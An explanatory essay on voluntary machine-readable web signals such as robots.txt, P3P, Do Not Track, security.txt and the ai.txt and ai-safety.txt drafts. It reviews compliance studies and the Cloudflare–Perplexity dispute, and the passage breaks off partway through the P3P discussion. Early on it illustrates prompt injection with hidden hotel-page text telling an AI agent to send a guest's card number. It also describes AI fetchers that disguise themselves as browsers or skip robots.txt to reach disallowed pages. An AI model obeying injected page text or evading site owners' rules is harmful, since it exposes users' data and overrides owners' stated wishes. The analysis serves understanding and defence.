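# Voluntary machine-readable web signals: why some are honoured and others ignored, and what this means for the safety of AI agents

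## What is a voluntary web signal, and what would it mean for one to work?

A voluntary web signal is a small machine-readable statement that a website or a browser publishes for other software to act on, in a format that gives no one the means to make that software act. The best known is the text file robots.txt. Suppose that a program collecting pages for a search engine arrives at a recipe site, example.com. It first fetches example.com/robots.txt and receives two lines:

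```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The site's owner uses the asterisk to address every program of this kind, and the second line to ask them all to stay out of the folder /drafts/. The folder isn't locked, so if the program requests a page from it, the site's computer sends the page like any other. Whether the drafts appear in the search engine therefore depends on whether the program's author, perhaps years earlier and without having heard of the recipe site, chose to write code that looks for such lines and follows them.

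*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, has defined the robots.txt format since 2022. It describes the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and says they are not a form of access authorization. It advises site owners who need real protection to require a login. Listing a private folder in robots.txt also tells everybody where it is.

The sender of a signal is the party that publishes it, and the recipient is the party whose software should act on it. Here the recipe site is the sender and the search engine is the recipient.

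### How software asks for a page

Every visit to a web page is an exchange between two programs. The client, usually a browser, sends a request, and the site's server sends back a response. In an example from *HTTP Semantics*, the specification of this exchange by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, a client asks for the file hello.txt at www.example.com. The server answers with the code 200, which means success, followed by the file's length, type and date of last change, and then the text itself.

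Those few facts travel in headers, which are labelled lines that come before the content of a message. Requests also have headers, and a header is one of the two usual places for a voluntary signal. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines Do Not Track as the header "DNT: 1", which a browser adds to its requests when its user prefers not to be tracked. Tracking here means collecting data about one person's activity across different sites and keeping, using or sharing that data elsewhere.

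Another header carries the user-agent string, the name the requesting program gives itself. Robots.txt depends on these names. An owner can write one group of rules for a crawler called ExampleBot and another, marked with an asterisk, for everyone else. Each crawler looks for the group with its own name before falling back on the asterisk group. But any program can send any name. Fielding and colleagues discourage using another program's name, but the only consequence they give is that a server may assume the visitor wants the pages tailored for that program.

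The second place for a signal is a file at an address that software can work out in advance, without searching. Robots.txt sits at the top level of a site. Most later files go under the path /.well-known/, which *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (Nottingham, 2019) reserves for information about a site as a whole. A public register of names keeps two formats from claiming the same address, but an entry in it is not evidence that any site publishes the file.

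Several kinds of program visit websites. A crawler follows links and automatically fetches many pages for a search index, an archive or the training of an AI model. A user-initiated fetcher is run by an AI service and fetches a page to help answer a user's question. An AI agent reads pages and also takes actions for its user, such as booking a room or filling in a form.

Because an agent can take actions, the text on a page can do more harm to its user than it could through a crawler. The agent's language model receives both the user's instructions and the page's contents as text, and may confuse the two. For example, a hotel page might contain a line in white letters on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to send the guest's card number to a certain address. A human visitor wouldn't see the line, but an agent might follow it. Text written so that an agent reading it will take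 it for an instruction is called prompt injection. Fane (2026), in *The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration*, adds that agents follow links without judgment and may expose their users' credentials to whatever they read, and proposes a new signal in response.

### What the standards bodies can compel

Two organisations publish most of the formats in question. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an industry body, does the same for the web. Neither can make anyone use what it publishes. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard as an explanation of how to do something, for those who wish to do it, and says the IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. W3C calls its finished standards Recommendations. When W3C (2002) gave that status to P3P, a format for privacy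 policies, it said the status meant that the text was stable and that W3C's members had reviewed it and favoured its wide adoption.

The word MUST, which appears in capitals throughout these documents, sets a condition for claiming to follow the standard. A company that makes no such claim breaks no promise by skipping a robots.txt file. Koster and colleagues can therefore describe the rules in that file as a request and, a few pages later, write that a crawler which has downloaded the file MUST follow the rules it can parse. Nottingham (2024) writes in *There Are No Standards Police* that nobody can penalise a program's author for violating a MUST, and that for every standard that succeeded, hundreds never caught on.

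Most successful standards need little enforcement. A site that departs from the formats browsers support will not display properly, so its owner conforms. Robots.txt lacks this incentive, because a crawler that ignores the file still works and collects more pages. Any pressure to comply has to come from outside the format, such as from a law or a company that others cannot risk annoying.

The formats also differ in standing. The IETF has published robots.txt as a proposed standard and security.txt, a file that explains how to report security holes, as an informational document. The ai-safety.txt proposal and the latest version of ai.txt, in which a site states what AI companies may do with its content, are only Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months at most. *AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) expires on 14 December 2026.

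### Requests and self-descriptions

Now let an AI agent visit the recipe site. At /.well-known/ai-safety.txt it finds, among others, these lines:

```
AI-Safe: true
Injection-Protected: true
```

Robots.txt is a request, a signal that asks the recipient to do something or refrain from it. The ai-safety.txt file is a self-description, in which the sender makes claims about itself and asks for nothing. The site owner claims that the site's own people wrote or reviewed its content and mean no harm to agents, and that they have hardened the content against prompt injection. Fane makes much the same distinction between preferences about the use of content and a site's account of its own safety, and notes that a site may publish both.

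A request fails when the recipient ignores it, even if the sender is sincere and the format is correct. A self-description fails when it is untrue, and the recipient's good behaviour doesn't help, because an agent can fetch the file, parse it correctly, believe it and then be attacked by the site. Fane concedes that a malicious site can publish exactly the two lines above while serving hostile content.

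Ignored requests and false declarations also do different damage. An owner whose request is ignored is roughly where they would have been without the file, except that the file has drawn attention to the folder. An agent that relaxes its defences because of a false declaration is worse off than one that never read it. The draft therefore forbids agents to relax their defences merely because a site claims to be safe, and it includes a field for an attestation, a third party's statement that it has checked the claim. The agent must still check that the attestation is about this site and comes from a verifier it trusts, because the site itself wrote the file that links to it.

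A signal can be false without anyone having lied. For example, a company might publish a security.txt file with the email address of the employee who handles reports of security holes. If the employee leaves and the mailbox closes but nobody updates the file, it still lists the old address. Foudil and Shafranovich, in *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, guard against this by requiring an expiry date and recommending that it be less than a year away. They also warn that an intruder who has taken over a website can rewrite the file to redirect reports.

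For any kind of signal, how easily anyone can detect a failure depends on what the signal is about. The recipe site's owner can check the server's log for visits to /drafts/, at least by programs that give their real names. But the owner cannot see whether a company that fetched a page properly then trained a model on it, which the line "Training: deny" in Cardillo's format asks it not to do. Some self-descriptions can be tested. One field in ai-safety.txt declares that the site does no cloaking, meaning it does not serve one version of a page to people and another to crawlers or agents. An agent can check this by fetching the page twice, once under a browser's name and once under its own, and comparing the results. A visitor has no such test for a claim about what a company does with customer records inside its own databases.

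### Four questions to ask of any signal

There are four separate questions to ask about a voluntary web signal: whether it is published, whether it is read, whether it is honoured, and whether it is true. People often answer one and assume they have answered another.

Publication is the easiest to measure. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found valid robots.txt files on 3,179 of 3,299 working sites of reputable news organisations, or 96.4%. This figure does not measure how crawlers behave. The meaning of a missing signal depends on the format. A crawler that learns there is no robots.txt file may fetch anything. If a browser sends no Do Not Track header, the website may interpret its absence however it chooses, within the law. An agent that finds no ai-safety.txt file has to proceed as though the site had declared nothing.

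A recipient reads a signal when its software fetches and parses it, but honours the request only by complying with it.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A thousand small museums with slow servers agree on a file, quiet.txt, that asks crawlers to stay away during opening hours, and 950 of them publish it. Twenty crawlers visit these museums regularly. Twelve of them fetch quiet.txt every morning, but all twenty still crawl during opening hours as much as before. The file scores 95% on publication, 60% on reading and zero on honouring. The museums' association could truthfully announce near-universal adoption, and a museum that searched its logs would find many requests for quiet.txt and might think the file was working. It would have to check its traffic during opening hours to see that the file had changed nothing.

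Midday traffic can also be misleading. If one of the twenty crawlers had always run at night, it would seem to honour the request even if its operator had never heard of it. Testing whether the file has any effect requires comparing the same crawler's behaviour before and after the file went up, or on museums with and without the file.

A museum could also set its server to refuse any visitor that gives a crawler's name. The midday traffic would drop, but not because of the request. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused to serve programs calling themselves ClaudeBot or Anthropic-AI, two names associated with the AI company Anthropic. These sites checked only the name, so the same program under another name would have got through.

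Strictly, only a request can be honoured and only a self-description can be true. But we can similarly ask whether anybody acts on a self-description, since an accurate security.txt file does no good if no researcher opens it. We can also ask whether a request expresses the sender's own wish. To ensure this, Fielding and Singer required the Do Not Track header to reflect a deliberate choice by the user, and forbade internet providers to add it for customers who had expressed no preference.

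### The five signals

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) is another voluntary web signal. W3C describes it as a standardized set of multiple-choice questions about a site's privacy practices. The site publishes its answers in machine-readable form, and the visitor's browser compares them with the visitor's preferences.

A format may circulate for years before a standards body adopts it, and some are never adopted, so the dates in the table need a little care. For Do Not Track, the table gives the year W3C's working group on tracking began, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The name ai.txt covers more than one format. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) mentions versions from the publisher Guardian News & Media and the company Spawning. Spawning's version, from 2023, is an opt-out, a signal that refuses a use that would otherwise go ahead,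 in this case text and data mining. Cardillo presents the 2026 draft as the successor to Spawning's version.

| Signal | Year | Sender | Recipient | What it conveys | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 1994; IETF standard 2022 | Website | Crawlers | Which parts of the site crawlers may fetch | Request |
| P3P | 2002 | Website | Browsers | How the site handles visitors' personal data | Self-description |
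| Do Not Track | 2011 | Browser, on its user's behalf | Websites, and other companies with content on their pages | That the user prefers not to be tracked | Request |
| security.txt | 2022 | Website | Security researchers and their tools | Where and how to report a security hole | Self-description |
| ai.txt | 2023; IETF draft 2026 | Website | AI companies' crawlers and agents | Whether they may train on, index or store the content, and on what terms | Request |

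The last column gives each format's main purpose, but some formats combine requests with self-description. An ai.txt file can include the site's name and a contact address, which are self-description. The Do Not Track specification also lets a website reply to a browser's request by declaring its own tracking behaviour.

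## Who obeys robots.txt, and when?

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, when one careless crawler could bring down a web server. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, which set out the format, describes robots that swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, followed endless links through generated pages, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes in a poll. Koster offered site owners a text file in which to list the parts of a site that robots should not visit, and warned them that nobody enforced it. The format remained an informal convention until 2022, when the IETF published it as a standard written by Koster and three Google employees.

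### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose that the owner of the recipe site has heard about AI training and now publishes a longer file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/christmas-cake

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /print/
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive many AI developers use for training. Googlebot is Google's main crawler.

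A crawler fetches the site's robots.txt file and looks for its own name, ignoring case. If GPTBot finds its name above the line "Disallow: /", it should fetch nothing, because every path on the site begins with a slash. If the file has neither a group for a crawler's name nor an asterisk group, that crawler may fetch any path.

Within its group, the crawler compares the address it is about to fetch with every rule, and the longest matching rule applies. The address /drafts/christmas-cake matches both rules in the asterisk group. The Allow rule is longer, so the crawler may fetch the cake recipe but not the rest of the folder. If matching Allow and Disallow rules are equally long, the Allow rule applies. The crawler may also fetch any address that matches no rule.

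The owner has accidentally let Googlebot into the /drafts/ folder by adding a separate group for it. Googlebot skips the asterisk group because it has its own, which doesn't mention /drafts/. To keep Googlebot out, the owner would have to repeat the /drafts/ line in Googlebot's group.

If a crawler can't get robots.txt, what it may do next depends on the status code the server returns. If the code is in the 400s, such as 404 for "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. A code in the 500s means that the server is failing, and the crawler must then treat the whole site as off limits. If the failure lasts a long time (Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days), the crawler may treat the file as missing. A server that refuses all of a crawler's requests, including the one for robots.txt, usually returns a 403, which oddly allows the crawler to act as though the site had no rules.

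Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt, normally for up to 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to have an effect. Many site owners also add a line such as "Crawl-delay: 30" to ask for 30 seconds between requests. This line isn't in the standard, and each crawler's operator decides whether to support it.

### The bargain with search engines

Search engines had good reasons to obey robots.txt voluntarily. Many of the pages that owners asked them to avoid were useless to them, such as duplicates or the endless monthly pages generated by online calendars, so skipping these pages saved bandwidth. Engines also had to revisit sites to keep their indexes current, and an annoyed owner could set the server to refuse them. Obeying meant giving up little, because owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent and so had little reason to ban more than necessary.

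AI companies send publishers far fewer readers than Google does. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports figures from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells AI companies licensed access to their pages. Of the visitors who reached these publishers from other sites and apps, roughly 80% came from Google and about 0.12% from AI tools. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* says that European publishers received one visitor from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots in the first half of 2026. A publisher therefore loses few readers by banning an AI crawler, while an AI company that obeys the ban loses access to the publisher's pages and gets nothing in return.

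Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries the traffic of millions of websites, notes that Googlebot crawls for both search and AI training. A publisher that bans it may vanish from search results. Google therefore lets owners ban a separate name in robots.txt, Google-Extended, which no crawler uses. The ban tells Google to keep indexing the site but not to train AI models on it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that owners can make this distinction only in robots.txt, because blocking Googlebot at the server would also lose them the search traffic. Owners have to trust Google to comply, since the crawling looks the same either way.

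Some publishers now allow AI crawlers in exchange for payment. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that lifted restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023, when OpenAI announced it, and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Publishers can sell access in this way only if the crawler obeys bans, because a company that ignores them can take the pages without paying.

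### Who writes rules for AI

Most large sites publish a robots.txt file, though estimates depend on the sample and on what counts as a file. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues tried the million most popular sites of April 2024 and reached 610,681. They report files on 582,281 of those (95%), but elsewhere in the paper they put the share at 83%. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, counted only valid files in its *State of Web Access 2026* and found them for 75.8% of 11,100 landing pages.

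Far fewer owners mention AI. In July 2025, 97.4% of the files examined in Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) used the asterisk, which covers any crawler not named separately. Only 7.4% of the files that Cui and colleagues collected name any of 18 bots linked to language models, and that list includes ordinary search crawlers such as Bingbot. Bigger sites are more likely to set rules for AI crawlers. Calvano found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites, and the scraping company Thunderbit found in 2026 that 20.3% of 7,248 top sites blocked at least one AI crawler. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) cites a Cloudflare scan from 5 October 2026 in which 703 of 4,261 files named GPTBot and 546 disallowed it.

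A site owner who wants to block AI companies but not search engines has to know a long and changing list of crawler names. Cui and colleagues looked at 98 sites whose written policies forbid AI training. Only 43 had banned GPTBot from the whole site. None had banned all 13 training-related bots on the researchers' list, and 18 allowed all of them. The researchers also found 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler and its rules for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. If a site bans GPTBot but allows CCBot, OpenAI may still get its content through Common Crawl's archive.

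Many individual artists have never heard of robots.txt or have no way to edit it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, and 59% had never heard of it. Of those who then read and understood a short explanation, three quarters said they would probably use it, although most doubted that AI companies would respect it. More than three quarters of the 1,182 artists' websites the researchers examined were on eight hosting services, and of these only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a switch that disallows ten AI user agents, and 17% of its artists had turned it on. Squarespace told them that the site "won't be scanned to train AI models", but robots.txt is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it.

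In the same study, however, 79 popular sites explicitly allowed GPTBot to crawl them. They included shops, whose owners may hope to gain customers, and right-wing misinformation sites, whose owners may hope that language models will repeat their claims.

### What crawlers did under test

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They recorded visits to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days in early 2025 and identified 130 bots by the names the bots gave. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. They started with the usual file, which disallowed only three paths, as a baseline. They then requested a 30-second delay between pages, next allowed access to only one folder, and finally disallowed the whole site. At the university's request, they exempted eight bots,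 most of them search crawlers, from the last two files.

The researchers measured compliance with the delay as the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. They measured compliance with the stricter files as the share of requests that went to permitted addresses. The total ban permitted only robots.txt itself.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One folder open | Total ban |
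|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants (user-initiated fetchers) | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100.0% |
| AI data scrapers (training crawlers) | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Search engine crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| SEO crawlers (for tools that analyse search rankings) | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Fetchers (mostly for link previews) | 92.7% | 27.7% | 37.7% |
| Intelligence gatherers | 80.9% | 37.2% | 9.4% |
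| Headless browsers (browsers run by a script, without a window) | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 48.6% | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| Average | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as rules get stricter, and the average compliance rates support this. But the figures for the rule requiring a delay between requests make bots look more obedient than they were. A visitor that opened one page and left counted as compliant, and some crawlers had always left long gaps between requests. Amazonbot scored 97%, which was not significantly better than before the delay was requested.

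Several AI companies' bots also obeyed the strictest file best. GPTBot, Amazonbot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot all scored 100% under the total ban. So did ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for ChatGPT users and is the only bot counted in the row for AI assistants. Bytespider, a crawler run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, scored 3%.

The 34.8% for AI search crawlers is low largely because of Applebot, which scored 4% although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. This may be because, according to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the university had given Googlebot almost free access. If so, Applebot broke the standard, which required it to follow the asterisk group, but it did not ignore the file. The figure for search engines is also doubtful, because it may include bots that the university had exempted. The four non-exempt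 search crawlers that Kim and colleagues name all scored at least 93% under the total ban.

Some bots hadn't read the new rules. In each test of the stricter files, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. On three sites whose files stayed the same, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reliably checked the file at least once a week. A bot that checks less often than that can break a new rule for days without its operator having chosen to.

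Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test with simpler files. They set up two websites, using robots.txt to ban all crawlers from one with an asterisk and AI crawlers from the other by name, and waited for visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI bots visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed. One of the seven was Applebot, and this time the files contained no Googlebot rules for it to follow. Bytespider read the file and ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

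Smaller developers complied far less often. ChatGPT's store offers thousands of add-ons by outside developers, some of which fetch pages with their own crawlers. Liu and colleagues got 23 such crawlers to visit their sites. Only one read and obeyed robots.txt, while 20 never requested it. Of the remaining two, one had a bug and one usually skipped the file. Reputation may explain the difference. Site owners recognise a large company's crawler and can complain about it or ban it, but hardly anyone has heard of the crawler behind a minor add-on.

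Cui and colleagues looked for signs of disobedience in the output of finished models. They gave models sentences from sites that ban AI crawlers and asked for the sentence that came next. Four commercial models each produced between 33 and 112 close matches. This is weak evidence that any crawler broke a rule. The prompts for these models included words from the correct answer, and the sentences dated from before 10 May 2023, when GPTBot had not yet been announced and no site owner could have banned it by name. The researchers acknowledge that the text could also have reached the models through Common Crawl, a licence or a reseller.

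### Fetchers that act for a user

Researchers have got different results from ChatGPT-User at different times. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to open pages on their two closed sites. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and did not request the pages. On 28 March 2025, Cui and colleagues allowed it to access all but one folder of a site, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that folder. Their server log shows that ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page.

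A difference in the rules might explain this. In both tests where ChatGPT-User obeyed, by Liu and by Kim, robots.txt disallowed the entire site. When Kim and colleagues left one folder open, only 13% of ChatGPT-User's requests were for permitted addresses. Compliance by GPTBot, also from OpenAI, was 100% under the total ban and 31% with one folder open. Perhaps OpenAI's software recognised a complete ban but mishandled partial ones, though nobody has tested this.

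OpenAI's documentation used to tell site owners that they could opt out of ChatGPT-User through robots.txt. OpenAI removed that wording on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The documentation now says that because a person starts the fetch, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

The most recent test found behaviour consistent with this. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked several companies' AI services about test pages the researchers controlled, between September and November 2026. They gave each company its own version of every page address, so they could tell which company was fetching a page, regardless of the name its program sent. Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested it. The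 researchers found no robots.txt requests from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, but they could not have recognised one with certainty. They couldn't tag the address of robots.txt because it is fixed, and xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser.

The test sites used by Chen and colleagues allowed every crawler to visit every page, so no fetcher had a prohibition to break. The test shows that ChatGPT-User doesn't request robots.txt, which is narrower than their summary that OpenAI and xAI don't honour it. OpenAI could in principle consult a copy fetched by another of its crawlers, but its statement that the rules may not apply makes this less likely.

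TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that, on working publishers' sites, the share of AI bot requests that went against robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. It reached 30% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Digiday. For ChatGPT-User the share that quarter was 42%, although OpenAI's promise to comply was still in place for most of the quarter. In TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, which covers 3,906 publishers, bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site, according to Digiday. PPC Land adds that about 15% of the page-fetching agents identified in Europe reached addresses closed to them.

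The rise from 3.3% to 30% does not mean that bots became nine times less obedient. As owners add bans, crawling that was previously allowed becomes a violation. The mix of bots also changed during 2025, as training crawls fell and fetches for answers rose. In addition, bots that obey a ban drop out of the count. If ten bots visit a site equally often and nine obey a new ban on all of them, all the remaining AI traffic breaks the rules, even though only one bot disobeyed. TollBit also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells publishers a way to charge the bots.

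### Should the rules apply when a person asks?

OpenAI reasons that a fetch on a user's behalf is more like a person clicking a link than a crawler sweeping a site, according to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*. There is a good case for this. A browser is also a program that fetches pages, and nobody expects it to read robots.txt first. The standard covers automatic clients and, as Chen and colleagues observe, doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. A blind person who has an assistant read a page aloud is doing what other people do with a screen, and a site owner who could forbid this would be deciding which tools people may read with. Google's documentation similarly says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, and Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same position on its fetcher Perplexity-User.

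Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users. The best argument for this policy is that such a fetch benefits the site's owner less than a click does. A person who clicks sees the whole page, including its advertisements, and may stay on the site, while a person who reads an AI's answer seldom visits. Often the user has also only asked a question, and the software has chosen which page to open.

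The AI company may also keep the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used pages fetched for one customer to answer questions from another. OpenAI reused a page for about half an hour, and the other two did so for a day or more. Search engines also share pages between users, but personal browsers don't.

The click analogy works best when a user pastes in an address and asks for that page, and worst when the software itself chooses many pages to open. Robots.txt can't express this difference, but it does let a site owner name a particular fetcher. An owner who banned all bots with an asterisk years ago may have been thinking only of search crawlers, but one who bans ChatGPT-User by name plainly means to block fetches made for users. A user who still wants the page can open it in a browser. The question is becoming more important because AI fetching prompted by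 users is growing quickly. On Cloudflare's network, it grew more than fifteenfold in 2025.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

This disagreement became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, published *Perplexity Is Using Stealth, Undeclared Crawlers to Evade Website No-Crawl Directives*. Cloudflare's engineers had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all bots in robots.txt. When they asked Perplexity what was on the sites, it answered in detail.

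According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, an undeclared program visited it instead. The program used the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac and switched between network addresses that Perplexity had not published. Cloudflare estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the undeclared program.

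Perplexity replied in a post called *Agents or Bots?* that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. It said the millions of requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that Cloudflare was wrong to treat its software as a crawler, because the software opens a page in response to a user's question and doesn't store the page for training.

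If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare overstated the volume by a factor of at least 65. That wouldn't explain how Perplexity came to describe sites that had banned every bot, and even 45,000 requests a day would be more than enough to visit them. Perplexity's main defence on that point was that rules for crawlers don't bind an assistant acting for a user, a position OpenAI adopted four months later. But OpenAI's fetcher still identifies itself, so site owners can block it at the server, whereas the program Cloudflare described would have prevented them from doing so.

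### False names and revealing paths

Calling itself Googlebot helps a bot escape notice in a server's logs and get past blocks on unfamiliar bots. If the bot ignores robots.txt, the name has no further benefit under the file's rules. The false name also distorts compliance statistics, because a researcher who identifies bots by name will attribute the impostor's behaviour to Google.

Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each request came from. If more than 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated requests in its name from other networks as suspicious. They found suspicious requests for 18 bots, but these were a small share of the traffic, such as 33 of 9,103 requests for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 for the Chinese search crawler Baiduspider. The university already filtered out some impostors, so the true numbers are probably higher. Some flagged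 requests may also be genuine. The method flagged requests in ClaudeBot's name from Google's cloud, but Chen and colleagues found that another Anthropic bot, Claude-User, uses both Google's and Amazon's networks.

A fetcher can evade robots.txt more effectively by posing as a person's browser, because the site owner then has no name to write a rule for. In tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question and used 7,774 network addresses for 8,286 requests. Studies that count bots by declared name, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, would miss such a fetcher. The compliance rates Kim and colleagues report therefore describe bots that identify themselves, which are probably better behaved.

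Owners can also harm themselves by listing a folder in robots.txt, because the file reveals the folder's name and someone looking for weaknesses may read it first. The recipe site's owner could write "Disallow: /d" instead, which covers the folder without naming it, but this would also close /desserts/ to search engines. Some owners deliberately list an empty folder that no page links to. Any program that requests this folder has very probably read the file and disobeyed it, so the owner can block that program.

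## Why did websites publish false privacy policies in P3P?

Thousands of websites published false P3P policies, mainly because Internet Explorer blocked many cookies that came without a policy but accepted them with almost any policy. P3P relied on websites to tell the truth, and Internet Explorer never checked whether their policies were true.

### From a privacy policy to eleven tokens

P3P was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, brought companies and consumer groups together to work on the idea, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*. W3C took it over in 1997.

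A site that adopted P3P translated its written policy into XML, a format that labels each piece of text with its meaning. The file named the company and answered P3P's multiple-choice questions about what data it collected, why, who else received the data, how long the company kept it, and whether visitors could see their own records. Browsers could find the policy through a file at a fixed address, /w3c/p3p.xml. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a shopper who wants a warning whenever a site asks for her telephone number. Her browser reads the policy for a shop's checkout page and warns her. A site lists only what it does, so leaving out a practice amounts to denying it.

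Browsers used P3P mostly to decide how to handle cookies. A cookie is a short piece of text that a site asks a browser to store and send back with later requests to that site. If the recipe site carries an advertisement from an ad network, the browser fetches it from the network's server, which can set a cookie too. This is called a third-party cookie because the visitor only meant to visit the recipe site. If the network also advertises on a news site, the browser sends it the same cookie when loading the advertisement there, so the network can tell that one person visited both sites.

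To let browsers decide quickly, P3P allowed a site to send a summary, the compact policy, in a header alongside the cookie:

```
Set-Cookie: id=48213
P3P: CP="NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM"
```

The cookie is invented, but the policy is real and was once very common. Each group of letters is a token with a fixed meaning. A final "i" means the practice applies only if the visitor opts in, and a final "o" means the visitor can opt out.

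| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NOI | We keep no information identified with you |
| ADM | We use data to run the website |
| DEV | We use data for research and development, without linking it to you |
| PSAi | If you opt in, we analyse your data under an ID code, not your name |
| COM | We collect information about your computer |
| NAV | We record which pages you visit and for how long |
| OUR | We share data with companies that help us serve you and may use it for nothing else |
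| OTRo | Unless you opt out, we share data with other companies accountable to us |
| STP | We keep data only as long as its purpose requires |
| IND | We may keep data indefinitely |
| DEM | We collect demographic data, such as your age or income |

STP and IND look contradictory, though a company could keep some data briefly and other data for ever.

### What Internet Explorer did with the tokens

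Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001, before P3P was final. Under its default setting, which Microsoft (2001) called Medium, the browser blocked third-party cookies that had no compact policy or an "unsatisfactory" one. Unsatisfactory roughly meant that the site used identifying data without giving the visitor a choice. If a cookie came from the site the visitor had opened, the browser accepted it without a policy, but deleted it at the end of the session if its policy was unsatisfactory.

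The policy above passes because it contains no token for identifying data. Lyon (2001) explained on a W3C mailing list that if a site listed ONL, the token for email addresses and other online contact details, Internet Explorer also required an "i" or "o" after tokens such as IVA, for analysing individuals. The browser looked for the letter but could not check whether the site really offered the choice that the letter indicated. It also did not read the full XML policy when deciding whether a policy passed.

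The default setting caused problems immediately. In internal documents described in BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache*, AOL complained that the browser was blocking cookies from its banner advertisements and showing error pages. Companies whose cookies were blocked needed a compact policy quickly.

### How many sites took part

In 2003 Byers, Cranor and Kormann found P3P policies on 588 of 5,856 sites, about 10%. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) reports a second check of the same sites in February 2006, which found policies on 13.6% of those that could be reached. Much of the growth came from US government sites, where the share with policies rose from 2% to 32%, probably because a 2002 law required federal agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies. On a list of popular commercial sites, the share fell from 31% to 25%.

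The researchers also ran about 20,000 search terms from AOL users through three search engines in the summer of 2005. About 10% of the top-20 results had a P3P policy, and for shopping searches 21% did. These percentages count search results, not separate sites. In the general searches, 28% of the results with a policy had Yahoo's, because Yahoo automatically served its own policy on its web-hosting customers' sites. Cranor and colleagues point out that a customer might handle data quite differently from Yahoo. The policy Yahoo served on that customer's site could then be false.

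### A third of compact policies could not be right

A program can't check whether a policy is true, because that means comparing it with what the company does. For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues therefore wrote software to find compact policies that broke P3P's rules or contradicted themselves. They collected policies from 33,139 sites in August 2010 and ran three checks on each.

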